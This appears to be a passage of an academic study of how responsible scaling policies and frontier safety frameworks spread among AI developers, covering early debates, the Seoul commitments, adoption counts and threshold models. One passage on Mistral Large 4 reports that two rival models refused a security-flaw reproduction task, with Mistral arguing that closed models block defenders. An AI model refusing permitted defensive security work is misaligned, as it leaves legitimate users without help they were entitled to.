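Karnofsky's primer gives figures for a case much like Northlight's. The malicious novice has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and the commitment applies once a model's coaching would give that person a substantial chance, possibly more than 10 percent, of releasing a catastrophic weapon. Unless a developer can reliably block such coaching and protect the weights from terrorists, it should not deploy the model or even store it. People who expect such a model soon can agree to this, and so can people who think it will never exist, because they expect the commitment to require little more than some testing.

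Anthropic borrowed a second frame from biology, modelling its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are no more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Anthropic placed its own Claude models at this level. ASL-3 begins when a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

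Linking the new norm to an accepted standard should help it spread, but the two systems are less alike than the comparison suggests. Anthropic pointed out that the biosafety system is relatively stable, while its own levels would almost certainly need rapid revision. A laboratory also usually knows which organism it is handling, whereas an AI developer has to work out what its model can do.

The name "responsible scaling" caused the most trouble because it suggested to people who wanted a pause that scaling would continue. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. But he worried that campaigning for one might produce only a partial pause. For example, a ban might stop large training runs but let companies keep improving their hardware and algorithms, so progress would jump once it ended. He thought a much larger coalition would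 agree to pause under stated conditions than to pause immediately.

Hubinger went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), arguing that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into their policies. Someone with no such condition, he argued, wants a permanent stop, which he considered unrealistic for now. He also pointed out that the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and that companies give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. This probably made it easier to persuade companies to adopt the policies early, but it also makes early adoption weaker evidence of commitment, because those companies gave up little when they signed.

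### The objections of autumn 2023

The most detailed criticism came on 25 October from Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies. His *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023) argued that other dangerous industries already had better methods. They first decide how much risk is acceptable, then search systematically for ways things could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and reduce the risks until they fall within the limit. American regulators, for instance, require a nuclear reactor design to have a theoretical chance of core damage no higher than one in 10,000 per year.

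The new policies set limits on capabilities instead. One warning sign ARC Evals had suggested was a model that made most people with a life-sciences degree as effective at developing bioweapons as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model did this for only a tenth of them. He argued that nobody could answer without a stated level of acceptable risk. He had the same complaint about Anthropic's use of "unlikely", which might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He thought capability tests were useful as part of monitoring but could not replace an assessment of the risk itself.

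Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause". ARC Evals had suggested that a developer could keep scaling, even when this was unsafe, if less careful rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so. Campos replied that every company considers itself one of the careful ones, so all of them could use the exemption. He noted that Anthropic had included a weaker version of the clause.

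Christiano and Hubinger published their defences before Campos's post, so they answer the general criticism rather than his particular points. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which appeared the day before Campos's post, Christiano agreed that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. He estimated that very good ones might cut the risk tenfold, but conceded that critics could reasonably refuse to call a company "responsible" if it still caused a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he was willing to drop the name. He mainly argued that published policies give outsiders something specific to criticize and regulators tested procedures to build on. Hubinger likewise expected most companies to adopt a standard voluntarily and governments then to impose it on the rest.

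Christiano gave one numerical estimate for Anthropic's policy, putting the chance that its ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". Campos wanted this kind of estimate, but from an independent panel using a published method, and Christiano had helped design the idea behind the policy.

A commenter replied to Campos that nearly everyone agreed the existing policies were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was over whether adopting weak policies early would make strong regulation easier or harder to pass later. Campos feared that policymakers would mistake the policies for a solution and that there would be too little time to correct the mistake. The commenter expected new opportunities for legislation to keep appearing as AI became more important to the economy.

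Campos's argument about measurement is stronger, since Anthropic (2026) later found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. He acknowledged that his alternative also had a difficulty, because nobody understood large AI models well enough to estimate how often they would fail, as engineers can with reactors. Campos saw that gap in understanding as a reason for more caution, while ARC Evals saw it as a reason to begin with what people could already test.

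### Anthropic as promoter, first adopter and competitor

Christiano, Karnofsky and Donelan all said they were advocating the idea. Anthropic promoted it mainly by example. It said it hoped its policy would offer "useful inspiration" to policymakers, nonprofits and other companies. It also said that a "race to the top" might start if the leading laboratories adopted the approach as a standard. Companies would then have to solve safety problems before they could build and sell more powerful models, so competition would push them to do so faster.

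In 2026, Anthropic looked back on the four-part theory of change behind its RSP. The policy would force the company's staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. Rivals would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would see the danger and help. Anthropic thought only some of this had worked.

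The theory depends on rivals or governments responding. If they don't, a company that holds back a model loses business. Karnofsky makes this condition explicit in his version of the race to the top, where he imagines a world in which developers can build and deploy powerful models only with strong safeguards in place. He and Christiano both acknowledged that voluntary policies cannot create that world.

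Critics viewed Anthropic's role less favorably. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the policies suited companies that wanted to keep scaling without accountability, and would lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Another commenter, on Hubinger's post, complained that supporters of the policies made stronger proposals harder to achieve by calling them unrealistic.

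The announcement gives this reading some support. Anthropic assured customers that the RSP "will not alter current uses of Claude". It already had in place the ASL-2 measures that applied at the time, and these overlapped significantly with what companies had promised the White House in July. But Anthropic also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and it later said that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for ASL-3. If that account is right, the policy became costly before its strictest terms applied.

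A commercial motive would not disqualify Anthropic as a norm entrepreneur. The term describes what an actor does, and Anthropic did promote the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink don't require entrepreneurs to act against their own interests. In *The Role of Business in Global Governance* (2010), Annegret Flohr, Lothar Rieth and colleagues argued that corporations can be norm entrepreneurs, helping to set standards as well as following those that governments and campaigners set.

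The motive still matters for predicting what happens next, but it's hard to infer from Anthropic's wish that rivals would follow. A company that only wanted to stand out would prefer that nobody copied it, so the wish counts against that explanation. But a company that had accepted burdensome limits would want its competitors to face them too, whether or not it cared about safety. Better evidence would be how Anthropic acted when one of its models reached a threshold and rivals were free to carry on, but it had no such model in September 2023.

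### Checking the originators' own histories

Most accounts of how the norm began come from people who helped start it, so they need checking against documents from the time. For example, Anthropic's 2023 announcement includes two parts of its four-part theory, the pressure on its own staff and the race to the top, but not the plan to use thresholds to build consensus or the hope that governments would step in at the higher levels. Anthropic may well have held both of those ideas privately at the time, but a retrospective account written two and a half years later can't establish that.

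Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that its RSP had encouraged others, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight. The order of events fits Anthropic's claim, but it fits other explanations equally well. Donelan had asked both companies about capability scaling in September 2023, ARC Evals already worked with OpenAI, and Karnofsky was encouraging companies to adopt such policies. To show that Anthropic's example led the other two companies to act, a researcher would need internal evidence of their reasons, such as drafts, minutes or interviews.

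METR's history has a similar problem, because METR edited its founding post on 26 October 2023. Some readers had worried that the post presented the policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. In a revised paragraph near the top, METR now says that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and that the policies are not meant to replace regulation. METR discloses the edit in a footnote and links to the original, which researchers need to read to learn what ARC Evals was proposing in September.

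## Counting adopters and locating the tipping point

When the Seoul summit opened on 21 May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frontier safety frameworks. They made up 19 percent of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, or 15 percent of the twenty that eventually signed. Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm rarely tips before about one-third of the population has adopted it, and both figures are well below that threshold. But if the population is only the few developers with the most capable models, most of them had adopted the norm before the summit. Any count therefore depends on which companies belong to the population and what a company must do to count as an adopter.

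### Which companies to count

The obvious population to count is the first sixteen signatories, because they made the promise. AGORA's copy of the commitments lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit at which the frameworks were due. Magic had probably published its framework by then, so its signature raised both the number of adopters and the size of the population.

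A narrower population would include only frontier developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a rough guide to which companies these are. It is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Those four volunteered, so a capable developer that declined would be missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies: the same four plus xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

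The widest useful population also includes large developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. When Mistral released a new model in October 2026, it compared the model's coding with that of systems from all three. Leaving out companies that compete directly with signatories will make the norm look more widespread than it is.

Finnemore and Sikkink allow for norms that hold in only one region, and the signatories divide by country. By December 2025, all but two of the eleven American signatories (IBM and Inflection) had published, while none of the three Chinese signatories had. The numbers are small, but the overall figure of 60 percent describes neither group well.

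### What counts as adopting

Signing is the easiest act to assign a date to, but also the least informative. Sixteen companies signed on one day and four more on another, so the signatures show no gradual rise that could contain a tipping point. And if the population includes only signatories, the adoption rate will always be 100 percent.

Publishing a framework is a better measure, since each company had to do it separately, but it is weak evidence of quality. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks, and the median score was about 18 percent. They calculated that a company copying the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54 percent.

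A stricter count would include only companies that have put their frameworks into practice. The Future of Life Institute describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, although OpenAI first published its framework in 2023. By this measure, only two of the nine companies had fully or almost fully adopted the norm by June 2026. But the Institute's descriptions are based partly on companies' own survey answers, so publication remains the safer basis for a count.

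### The dates

The table lists the twelve publishers in METR's order. The last column shows the cumulative share of all twenty signatories.

| Order | Company | First published a framework | Signed at Seoul or later | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Seoul | 5% |
| 2 | OpenAI | December 2023 | Seoul | 10% |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul | 15% |
| 4 | Magic | Between Seoul and February 2025 | Later | 20% |
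| 5 | Naver | Between Seoul and February 2025 | Seoul | 25% |
| 6 | Meta | Early February 2025 | Seoul | 30% |
| 7 | G42 | About 6 February 2025 | Seoul | 35% |
| 8 | Cohere | February 2025 | Seoul | 40% |
| 9 | Microsoft | Probably February 2025 | Seoul | 45% |
| 10 | Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | Seoul | 50% |
| 11 | xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Seoul | 55% |
| 12 | Nvidia | By March 2025 | Later | 60% |

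Some of these dates are firmer than others. METR doesn't say its list is chronological, but the dates in the companies' file names run in the same order. The address of G42's document contains what looks like a timestamp for 6 February 2025. Cohere's file name includes the month, Amazon's seems to refer to 7 and 9 February, and xAI's draft is dated 20 February. A date in a file name shows when someone prepared or uploaded the document, which may not be the day it was published. Microsoft's file name has no date, so its place in the table depends on METR's order.

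One-third of the twenty signatories is 6.7, so the seventh company to publish took adoption past one-third. In METR's order, that was G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, which published four days before the Paris summit opened. If only the first sixteen signatories are counted, one-third is 5.3 and the sixth publisher crosses the threshold. That is also G42, because Magic had not yet signed and is excluded.

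This date is fairly robust. If two neighbours in the list are in the wrong order, the seventh publisher still falls in February 2025. If only frameworks that state thresholds for severe risk count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia drop out and the seventh framework is Microsoft's, probably published a few days later.

The count then stopped rising, with METR finding twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. Firm evidence for 2026 covers only some of the holdouts. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework by 3 June 2026. The total for the end of 2026 is at least twelve, unless a company has withdrawn its framework, and could be sixteen if the other four holdouts on METR's list have published since December 2025.

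The population matters much more than the exact dates:

| Population | Size | Published before Seoul | Publisher that reached one-third | Published at last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in METR's pilot | 4 | 3 (75%) | OpenAI, December 2023 | 4 (100%) |
| Companies graded by the Future of Life Institute | 9 | 3 (33%) | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 5 (56%) |
| First signatories | 16 | 3 (19%) | G42, February 2025 | 10 (63%) |
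| All signatories | 20 | 3 (15%) | G42, February 2025 | 12 (60%) |
| All signatories plus DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | 23 | 3 (13%) | Cohere, February 2025 | 12 (52%) |

More than one-third of the companies closest to the frontier had adopted the norm before any government asked for a joint pledge. In the larger populations, adoption passed one-third in the week before the deadline, and the deadline itself gave companies a reason to publish then. The result weakens as the population widens. If the world had more than thirty-six large developers and only twelve had published, adoption would not have reached one-third.

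The result also depends on which rule is counted. Among the twenty signatories, the publication rule passed one-third, but the stopping rule, as companies wrote it into their own frameworks, never did. All twenty accepted the stopping rule on paper when they signed, but only six (30 percent, one company short of a third) have frameworks that set conditions for halting both development and deployment, and only four (20 percent) make firm promises on both. Commitments among the six have since weakened overall. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

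Reaching one-third also doesn't establish that the norm tipped at that point. For norms written into treaties, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest another marker, the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force, because its drafters presumably considered that number enough. The Seoul commitments set no such threshold and applied to each company as soon as it signed, so the text doesn't indicate how many adopters its drafters considered a critical mass.

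### How a cascade can stop after one firm

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why the share of adopters alone is a poor guide to what will happen next. In the model he described in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. Thresholds differ because people weigh the risks and benefits differently. The same model works for firms deciding whether to publish a framework.

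If ten firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the firm with a threshold of 0 publishes regardless of what the others do. That one adopter is enough for the firm with a threshold of 1 to publish. Two adopters are enough for the next firm, and so on until all ten have published.

If the second firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first firm still publishes, but no firm has a threshold of 1. The second and third firms are both waiting for two adopters, and there is only one, so adoption stops.

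To find the outcome in general, let *N(k)* be the number of firms whose threshold is *k* or less. If *k* firms have adopted, *N(k)* will have adopted by the next round, and the process stops when *N(k)* equals *k*. In the first case *N(0)* is 1, *N(1)* is 2, and the number of adopters keeps rising to 10. In the second case *N(0)* is 1 and *N(1)* is also 1, so adoption stops at one firm.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet nine fewer firms adopt. An observer who saw one adopter in ten would probably conclude that the industry disliked the norm, although nine of the ten firms are as willing as before. A government could reverse the failure by persuading just the second firm to publish. The third firm would then see two adopters and follow, and the rest would follow in turn.

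The actual count paused at twelve. If the remaining signatories had had time to react, the model implies that none of them had a threshold of twelve or less. They might have been waiting for more companies or for one particular company, or they might have been indifferent to what others did. The count doesn't show which. The simple model also treats all adopters alike, whereas a developer surely pays more attention to OpenAI than to Naver. Granovetter allowed for this by letting people give extra weight to their friends.

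Companies occasionally come close to announcing their thresholds. In its early 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause, but none of the companies committed to moving first. The Future of Life Institute points out that each statement depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

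In the model, this is a group of ten firms that each have a threshold of nine. No firm stops, because *N(0)* is 0. But if all ten stopped together, each would see nine others stopping and would have no reason to start again. The firms could hold the same preferences in both situations, but they could get from the first to the second only if they had a way to move together. This problem hardly arose for publication, because Anthropic was willing to go first.

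### The experiment behind the 25 percent figure

The 25 percent figure often cited in discussions of tipping points comes from *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, in which Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how large a minority must be to overturn an established convention.

The researchers recruited people for ten online groups of roughly twenty to thirty members. In each round, the software paired members at random, showed each pair a picture of a face and asked both people to name it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Members saw only what their own partners had typed, but each group still settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always gave the same new name, even when it didn't match. The size of this committed minority varied by group.

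When confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, they made little difference and the old name survived. At around a quarter or slightly more, most or all of the other members switched to the new name. The researchers had predicted such a tipping point from a mathematical model, in which more confederates are needed to displace the old name if people remember more past rounds when they choose.

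Twenty-five percent of the twenty signatories is five, and by METR's order the fifth to publish was Naver. The rush of February 2025 does not necessarily confirm the experiment's result, because the experiment differs from the AI industry in ways that matter. In the experiment, any name for a face was as good as another, and people gained by matching whichever name their partners used. A developer gains much less by matching its rivals, and under the stopping rule it may lose a great deal. Members of the groups knew nothing about the group as a whole, whereas every developer can read every published framework. The confederates never gave up, because the researchers had told them not to, but Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause.

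The one-third figure comes from states, which are more numerous than AI developers and mostly took years to decide. Among twenty companies, the gap between 25 percent and one-third is only two adopters. The companies are also very unequal, so replacing Naver with Anthropic in the list of adopters would greatly change the norm's prospects without changing the percentage. Both figures are best used as reminders that adoption can speed up well before a majority has joined.

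### The companies that have not published

METR's December 2025 list names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because they published something else. METR does not explain why any of the six lacks a framework.

Mistral, the largest European developer, has come closest to supplying one. The Future of Life Institute quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as calling warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Mensch thinks large companies exaggerate these risks to win regulation that would shut out smaller competitors, and he worries more about AI's influence on how people think and vote. In 2024 he said there was little scientific evidence for existential risks, or for the claim that language models could help make biological weapons. These views explain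 why Mistral might see little point in a framework, but not why it promised to publish one or signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Zhipu's position is almost the reverse. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement goes further than any of the twelve published frameworks, but Zhipu has not published a framework of its own. The Future of Life Institute criticizes the company for leaving existential safety to government guidance. Unlike Mistral, Zhipu answered the institute's survey.

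It is harder to tell why the remaining four did not publish. Microsoft hired Inflection's founding chief executive and much of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed at Seoul, so Inflection may have had little frontier work left for a framework to cover. MLex describes 01.AI as a specialist in open-source language models and MiniMax as a maker of multimodal models and chatbots that play characters. Both signed three days before the deadline, and according to METR's list, neither had published a framework ten months later. The Technology Innovation Institute is a research body in Abu Dhabi. G42 is from the same city and did publish, so local conditions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

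DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks, although both have joined a Chinese industry pledge. They broke no promise by not publishing, so others are the ones applying the publication rule to them. DeepSeek's leaders seldom speak in public, and the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. DeepSeek's silence is therefore weak evidence of its view of the norm.

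### xAI, the late adopter

xAI signed at Seoul but had only a draft framework by February 2025. The draft listed thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. xAI published a finished version on 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline. If a draft doesn't count, METR's total for March 2025 should be eleven, and xAI became the twelfth adopter that August. This would make it the only company to adopt after the early months of 2025.

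The finished document still describes procedures that xAI "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found nothing in it that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The institute gave xAI a D for its safety framework and gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no frameworks, a D-minus. It says the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect the regulation they work under. Even so, a company can evidently go from holdout to adopter by doing very little.

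### Which holdouts are critical

Inflection is probably not a critical actor. If the other large developers all kept dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, Inflection, which has few frontier ambitions, would not undo their work. The case for counting Mistral as a critical actor is much stronger, because of a model it released in October 2026.

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Mistral reports that the model ranks among the top five in the world on an independent index of how well AI finds and fixes security flaws. On one test, in which models must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it, it scored 82 percent, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral first offered the model through its own service and had security specialists, selected partners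 and government bodies try to break it. Later that month, Mistral released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can now run and modify the model.

Mistral argues that this helps defenders. Security work often begins by proving that a flaw is real, and a closed model may block that step. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company is pitching the model to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. Both arguments have some force. But a developer can't recall weights once others have copied them, so a framework ought to state the conditions for release in advance. Unless Mistral published a framework after June, outsiders had no stated threshold for judging the release.

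The Chinese developers are probably critical for the same reason. Mistral claims a wide lead on the security index only over open-weight models from outside China, which suggests that at least one Chinese model is close to it or ahead. An attacker could switch to one of those models if only Mistral adopted the norm, or to Mistral's if only DeepSeek did.

Growth after the one-third mark looks smaller when only critical actors are counted. Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia raised the number of adopters from seven to twelve, but only xAI is among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. The four of those nine that had not adopted by June 2026 were Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which release the weights of powerful models.

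## Testing whether the Seoul pledge set off a cascade

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a virtual session for world leaders on the first day, and the UK government announced that the two countries had "secured" the companies' promises.

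The pledge drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The other thirteen companies were promising something new, but they risked little by promising it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, complained in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* that he saw no "mention of consequences". Developers had also been slow to keep an earlier summit promise. Four had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test their models before release, but three had not yet done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. It was therefore far from certain that the new frameworks would appear.

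### Four predictions

Life-cycle theory predicts that if the Seoul pledge set off a cascade, adoption should have sped up afterwards. Companies where nobody had been asking for a framework should have published one anyway, just as some countries without suffrage campaigns gave women the vote after 1930. Earlier adopters and monitors should have pressed the rest to follow, and the companies that held out should have felt they owed people an explanation.

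Adoption sped up only around the Paris deadline, after eight fairly quiet months. The companies that quickly followed G42 had probably started their frameworks well before it published, which weakens the argument that the tipping point came when G42 took adoption past one-third of the signatories. Amazon must have started well before then, because it apparently finished its framework about three days after G42 published, and it thanks METR for feedback during drafting. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post written when Meta's framework came out, predicted several more within a week as companies tried "to look like they're meeting" the Seoul commitments, a prediction that required knowing only the date of the deadline.

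It is harder to tell whether anyone inside a company wanted a framework before outsiders asked for one. The company's publications from before Seoul are a rough guide. In October 2023 Microsoft (2023) described a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before release, and Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) covered model evaluation and risk assessment. Both companies therefore had staff doing related work, and some of them may well have wanted a framework.

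Cohere is a better example of adoption without much internal demand, because it published a framework despite doubting some of the dangers such documents usually address. On the day Cohere signed the pledge, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, and wanted companies to focus on the risks "most likely to create problems". Cohere later left nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI out of its framework because, as Stelling and colleagues report, it considered research on those risks immature.

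Other companies' stated reasons also point to an outside push. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents the company's framework as "in line with the commitment" it made at Seoul. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) traces its "genesis" to the same pledge, and Amazon describes its framework as consistent with its endorsement of the pledge. Meta also used its announcement to argue that open-source AI was essential to American leadership, so it clearly had other audiences in mind.

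These statements are good evidence that the Seoul pledge mattered. But all three companies had promised to publish, so their doing so doesn't show that they were following other companies. A better test of a cascade is whether companies that had not made the pledge also published. On METR's list, Magic is the only company that may have done so, and it later signed the pledge.

xAI gave no such reason. One copy of its draft framework is dated 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and another 20 February. In the draft, xAI (2025) does not mention Seoul. It limits the document to future models "not currently in development", writes its thresholds as "X%" with sample figures beside them, and promises an updated version within three months. The date is hard to explain without the Seoul deadline. xAI apparently wanted something to show on the day, but not something that would restrict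 any model it was already building.

There is plenty of evidence that monitors have put pressure on companies. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, set up a Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the signatories. METR lists the companies that have published safety policies and offers to help companies write them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour their commitment, and adds that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies. Critics who call non-publication a broken promise are treating publication as a duty.

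xAI shows how much this pressure could achieve. The company missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025, and the Midas Project drew attention to this, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The pressure may have helped to get the document finished by August, but it did not make the document strict. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little, and its author noted that xAI had not replied to the criticism.

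Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, sees signs that pressure is working. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), he says that more than half of the companies answered the institute's latest survey, after little or no interest at first, and that this "shows that they care". Five of the nine companies answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and the first three had no framework. Companies that already follow the publication rule seem more likely to answer the survey.

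Pressure from earlier adopters is less visible. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta later joined, and Amazon names the forum in its framework as a place to share findings and warnings about threats. This contact probably helps companies learn from each other, but developers seem to leave most public criticism of holdouts to nonprofits. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, governments censure one another more directly.

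The holdouts' explanations are also incomplete. IBM pointed to its existing practices. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had said by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk. In 2026, Mistral responded to a failing grade from the institute by telling Axios that the index penalized open models, and that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what was safe for everyone was itself a risk. This response defends how Mistral releases models but doesn't explain why it lacks a framework.

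Other companies missed the deadline more quietly. Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, said on signing day that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France, but by December 2025 Inflection had not published one. A company with few customers and little press coverage can apparently break the promise without having to say much about it.

### Three other explanations

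A cascade is only one possible explanation for the record. Governments may have arranged the outcome, the deadline may have led companies to publish at about the same time, or companies may have been preparing for regulation. These explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for the months after Paris.

| Explanation | Rush before the deadline | New publishers afterwards | Publishers that never signed |
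|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Governments arranged it | Possible | Not expected | Not expected |
| Fixed deadline | Expected | A few latecomers | Not expected |
| Expected regulation | Not expected | Expected near legal dates | Expected where the law applies |
| Record to December 2025 | Yes | Nvidia by March, then only xAI's finished version | None on METR's list |

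The best explanation of the signatures is that governments arranged them, because sixteen companies do not agree to the same text on the same day just by watching one another. It is a weaker explanation of why companies published their frameworks, because governments had become less interested in safety by the time these were due. The Paris summit focused heavily on economic opportunity, as Lawfare reports, and companies published anyway. Invitations, early drafts and any refusals from the spring of 2024 would show how hard the two governments had to work for each signature. The public statements from signing day do not show this, since the companies wrote them for a government press release.

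Some signatories surely expected regulation. Semafor reported that European Union ministers approved the AI Act on the day the companies signed, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". But the rush of publications came just before the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon cited the Seoul pledge rather than a coming law.

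xAI's later behaviour fits legal deadlines better. xAI (2025) dated a new version of its framework 31 December 2025, the day before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. The June 2026 version (xAI 2026) takes its terminology from the European Union's code of practice. Internal legal advice from late 2024 would show whether other companies were also concerned about legal requirements when they wrote their first frameworks.

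The deadline explains the rest of the record well: the quiet months after Seoul, the rush in February and the near-halt afterwards. A cascade could also have produced the rush, but the cascade should have lasted longer and reached companies outside the pledge.

### Publishing for appearance

A company can publish a framework without using it. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because the people around them consider those structures proper. These organizations then keep the structures separate from their daily work, so they win approval without disruption, and they avoid close inspection that might reveal the gap. If a company adopted its framework only ceremonially, the wording would probably be loose and internal enforcement weak. The most direct evidence of ceremonial adoption would be a company ignoring its framework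 when deciding whether to release a model.

The Midas Project (2025) announced its tracker's results nine days after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade of the sixteen original signatories, a B-, and six companies received an F. METR also counted six original signatories without a framework, so the Fs may mostly mark companies that published nothing suitable. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had published something. The Midas Project found vague thresholds at every company, though it credited several with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons. It did not explain in the announcement how it turned these findings into grades, so the grades are best read as one watchdog's opinion.

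The assessment by Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, is easier to check. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent on one it fully meets, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores. The totals ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. OpenAI came second with 33 percent and G42 third with 24 percent. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

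These low totals depend heavily on the benchmark. Campos, a co-author, criticized the first responsible scaling policies in 2023, and the criteria come from his and his colleagues' work on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scorers look for an explicit level of acceptable risk, which puts frameworks built on capability thresholds at a disadvantage. A low score may show that a company disagrees with Campos, or that the field is young, rather than that the company is insincere.

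The results on individual criteria are more useful for detecting ceremony. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight had no executive responsible for risk. Most companies had written down how they would make a decision without assigning anyone independent to check it. This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would expect, though a company may have internal checks that it does not publish.

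Academics have mostly proposed ways to grade frameworks without grading any. Stelling and colleagues cite a rubric by Alaga and colleagues with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and a set of nine criteria by Titus, and note that neither paper applied its criteria. Most published grades therefore come from nonprofits that want stricter frameworks. The table compares SaferAI's scores with the safety-framework grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and its December edition.

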